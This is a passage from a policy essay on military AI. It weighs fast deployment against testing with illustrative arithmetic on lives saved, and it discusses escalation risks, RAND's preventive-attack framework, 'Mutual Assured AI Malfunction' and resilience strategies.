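The argument is strongest for office work, where mistakes in a draft do little harm if somebody reads it before it goes out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours but could be drafted in five with AI's help, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon had to write about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If each took 200 hours, AI would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 people, though one official's example is a weak basis for that total.

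For weapons, the answer depends on how soon users notice a fault. Suppose a drone-defence system would save 20 lives a month, but a hidden fault would cause five deaths a month. Four months of testing would find the fault, and the repaired system would cause only one death a month. The table shows the net number of lives saved, counting from today.

| Plan | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
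| Deploy now, and nobody notices the fault | 180 | 360 |
| Deploy now, and developers fix the fault after two months | 220 | 448 |
| Test for four months, then deploy | 152 | 380 |

If users find the fault quickly, deploying immediately is best in both cases. If nobody notices it, testing first is better only when the system stays useful for more than 19 months from today. So a state that expects its advantage to vanish within a year can have good reason to skip the test, even though it knows the system probably has faults.

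The result changes if the fault can also cause a disaster. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, for instance by shooting down an airliner. That adds ten expected deaths a month, so the untested system saves a net five lives a month. Over 12 months it saves 60, compared with 152 for the tested one. Two months of use would probably not reveal such a fault because the disaster is so rare, and the accident itself might be the first sign of it.

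Early deployment therefore suits systems whose errors are frequent, visible and easy to undo, such as translation tools. Systems that search the Pentagon's own software for flaws also qualify, provided that engineers test each repair before installing it, because a false alarm wastes little more than an engineer's time. Guidance systems for one-way attack drones partly qualify, because operators soon see when a drone has missed, but they may never learn that a vehicle it hit belonged to a civilian.

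Errors in software that recommends targets can be hard to detect, because armed forces often cannot inspect the places they strike. A cyberattack may be impossible to undo once it has spread to unintended computers. Drones and missiles can also have mechanical faults that a software update cannot fix, as the United States found with its missile interceptors.

The case for learning through use is weakest for systems that advise leaders in a crisis, because crises are rare. A system may work well for years and then fail in its first crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders who don't understand such a system's limits will rely on it too much, especially when short of time. They cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

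Learning from use also requires somebody to record what happened and report errors in the field to the developer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases, which suggests that many were not doing so.

Armed forces can get some field experience without the risk if they run a new system alongside the old procedure and compare their answers before acting on either. Such a trial could need very few chips for language models that suggest targets. But it takes time and does not show how people will behave once they rely on the system.

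Avoiding accidents may also help a state to compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive edge. For instance, if two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 per cent a year rather than 2 because it loses less to AI accidents, it will be about a fifth larger than the other after 20 years. This is a good reason for a government to invest in safety, but officials who are thinking about the next six months will not find it persuasive.

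### When a working system alarms a rival

Suppose the NSA uses a new model to enter Chinese military networks while the United States is six months ahead in AI. Chinese defenders discover some of the intrusions. They can't tell whether the Americans are copying files or preparing to disable the networks in a war, and they don't know how many intrusions they have missed. American officials think they are using an advantage before it expires, but Chinese officials may think their country is becoming defenceless and that they have to act while they still can.

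Rendall and colleagues argue that governments could misjudge such a situation because they cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore each believe that they would win a war. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks were already compromised. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that even a false rumour of a rival's breakthrough could be destabilising.

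The danger is greatest if the rival fears losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. LawAI warns that such states will adopt high-risk strategies to preserve that ability. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state might even automate part of the decision to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Even a successful deployment might then leave the United States less safe than before.

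A government cannot easily reassure a rival by leaving AI to private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether AGI could tempt states into war. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. The table's last column extends these variables from AGI to the early deployment of less advanced military AI.

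| Variable | A preventive attack is likelier if | Possible effect of early deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | The state expects a large shift that leaves it vulnerable | Raises the danger by making the shift visible |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Force could stop the shift | Lowers the danger if the model already runs in many places |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects little retaliation | Lowers the danger if the system helps its owner to hit back |
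| Perceived inevitability of conflict | The attacker expects war or extreme demands anyway | Raises the danger if the owner uses the system aggressively |

Deploying military AI can provoke an attack or make one less worthwhile, depending on the system. A defensive system spread over many bases gives a rival little reason to strike and little to gain from it. A hacking campaign gives the rival a reason to strike, and if the campaign depends on one large data centre, a single strike could stop it.

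Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The risk is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

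How much an attack would destroy depends heavily on the risk of escalation. Powell's condition for war is Δ × (1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in power and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy, so a larger d requires a larger shift. If a strike on data centres would destroy a tenth of the prize without escalating, the shift would have to exceed 11 percentage points. If the strike also had a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that destroyed nine-tenths of the prize, the expected loss would be 26 per cent and the shift would have to exceed 35 points. The real threshold is probably higher, because the formula assumes that fighting settles the dispute, whereas a strike on data centres might only delay the rival.

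*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) reaches a similar result with another formal model. Preventive war is more likely when the shift in power is larger or war is less costly. The rising state cannot prevent war if the cost is below a certain threshold, and the declining state has nothing to gain from war if the cost is above a second, higher threshold.

The RAND study's most surprising conclusion is that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to attack with few losses, while a state without it would be going to war based on a forecast. The leading state may therefore be more dangerous than its rivals, who have more reason to expect an attack if it has already used temporary advantages aggressively.

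Experts disagree widely about these risks. Patell and Guest place Burdette at the low end and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at the high end. But public discussion of strikes has already begun. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might stop China from developing AGI. The options include military strikes on Chinese data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The Chinese news site Guancha called the idea extremely reckless and objected that it used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

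An exercise is not a plan, and one news site does not represent the Chinese government. But Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States, although its aim was not to stop anyone from developing AGI.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They predict that a great power will fear for its survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence. In Delaney's summary of the argument, the threatened power will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply. Since each side knows this, the three expect that neither will try to race ahead.

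They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, allow some insight into what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

Fear of retaliation restrains states in a nuclear standoff, but a race to AGI might have no comparable deterrent because, in Tan's model, the loser cannot strike back. MAIM is meant to make up for this by threatening the leader before it wins.

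The main objection, made in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that great powers would keep the peace by threatening each other with preventive war. The paper proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Such threats also require each side to recognise when the other has gone too far. AI research takes place inside commercial clouds, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* considers much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A state might bomb a data centre that was only being used to answer office workers' questions, or overlook a project that was about to succeed.

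Hacking is also an awkward basis for such threats, because software flaws can disappear once a state reveals them, or even before. MAIM could therefore create another situation in which a state has a reason to act early, before it loses the ability to do so.

MAIM would also divert some chips from research, though far fewer than a joint slowdown would, because each state would have to keep its means of attack ready and defend its own laboratories.

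### Riding out the race

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan for the United States to survive whatever happens in the race, not to win it or slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They drew on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines, which made a first strike less attractive because they would survive it.

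RAND's study of preventive attack also suggests "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attacker could not stop AGI development by destroying a few sites. Dispersal would hinder research more than deployment, because large training runs are harder to spread over many sites than inference is.

The main objection is that resilience may fail in the scenario that drives the race. If superintelligence gave one side a decisive military advantage, hardened data centres would not save the other. Supporters can answer that no attacker could be sure of such an advantage beforehand, and that each added defence makes a quick victory less certain. This answer is fairly strong for the AI of 2026, which cannot disarm a nuclear power, but weaker for superintelligence, which nobody has seen yet.

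Countermeasures can also look threatening. A network that shoots down drones protects a base from attack, but it would also protect the base from retaliation if the base were used to attack first. Resilience measures are least provocative when they only help a country recover, such as spare power supplies or backups of important data.

Neither sabotage nor resilience determines what the leader would do with its power. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten another state's survival, through measures such as public promises and limits on how agencies may use their models. They concede that promises are hard to believe when breaking them could bring enormous gains, and that a later president may have other intentions. Restraint becomes easier if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would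 exploit one, because a little reassurance may be enough.

A modest step of this kind would be to keep AI-assisted hackers out of the networks that control Chinese nuclear weapons. China could not fully verify this restraint, but if its defenders never found an intruder there, they would have one less reason to think time was running out.
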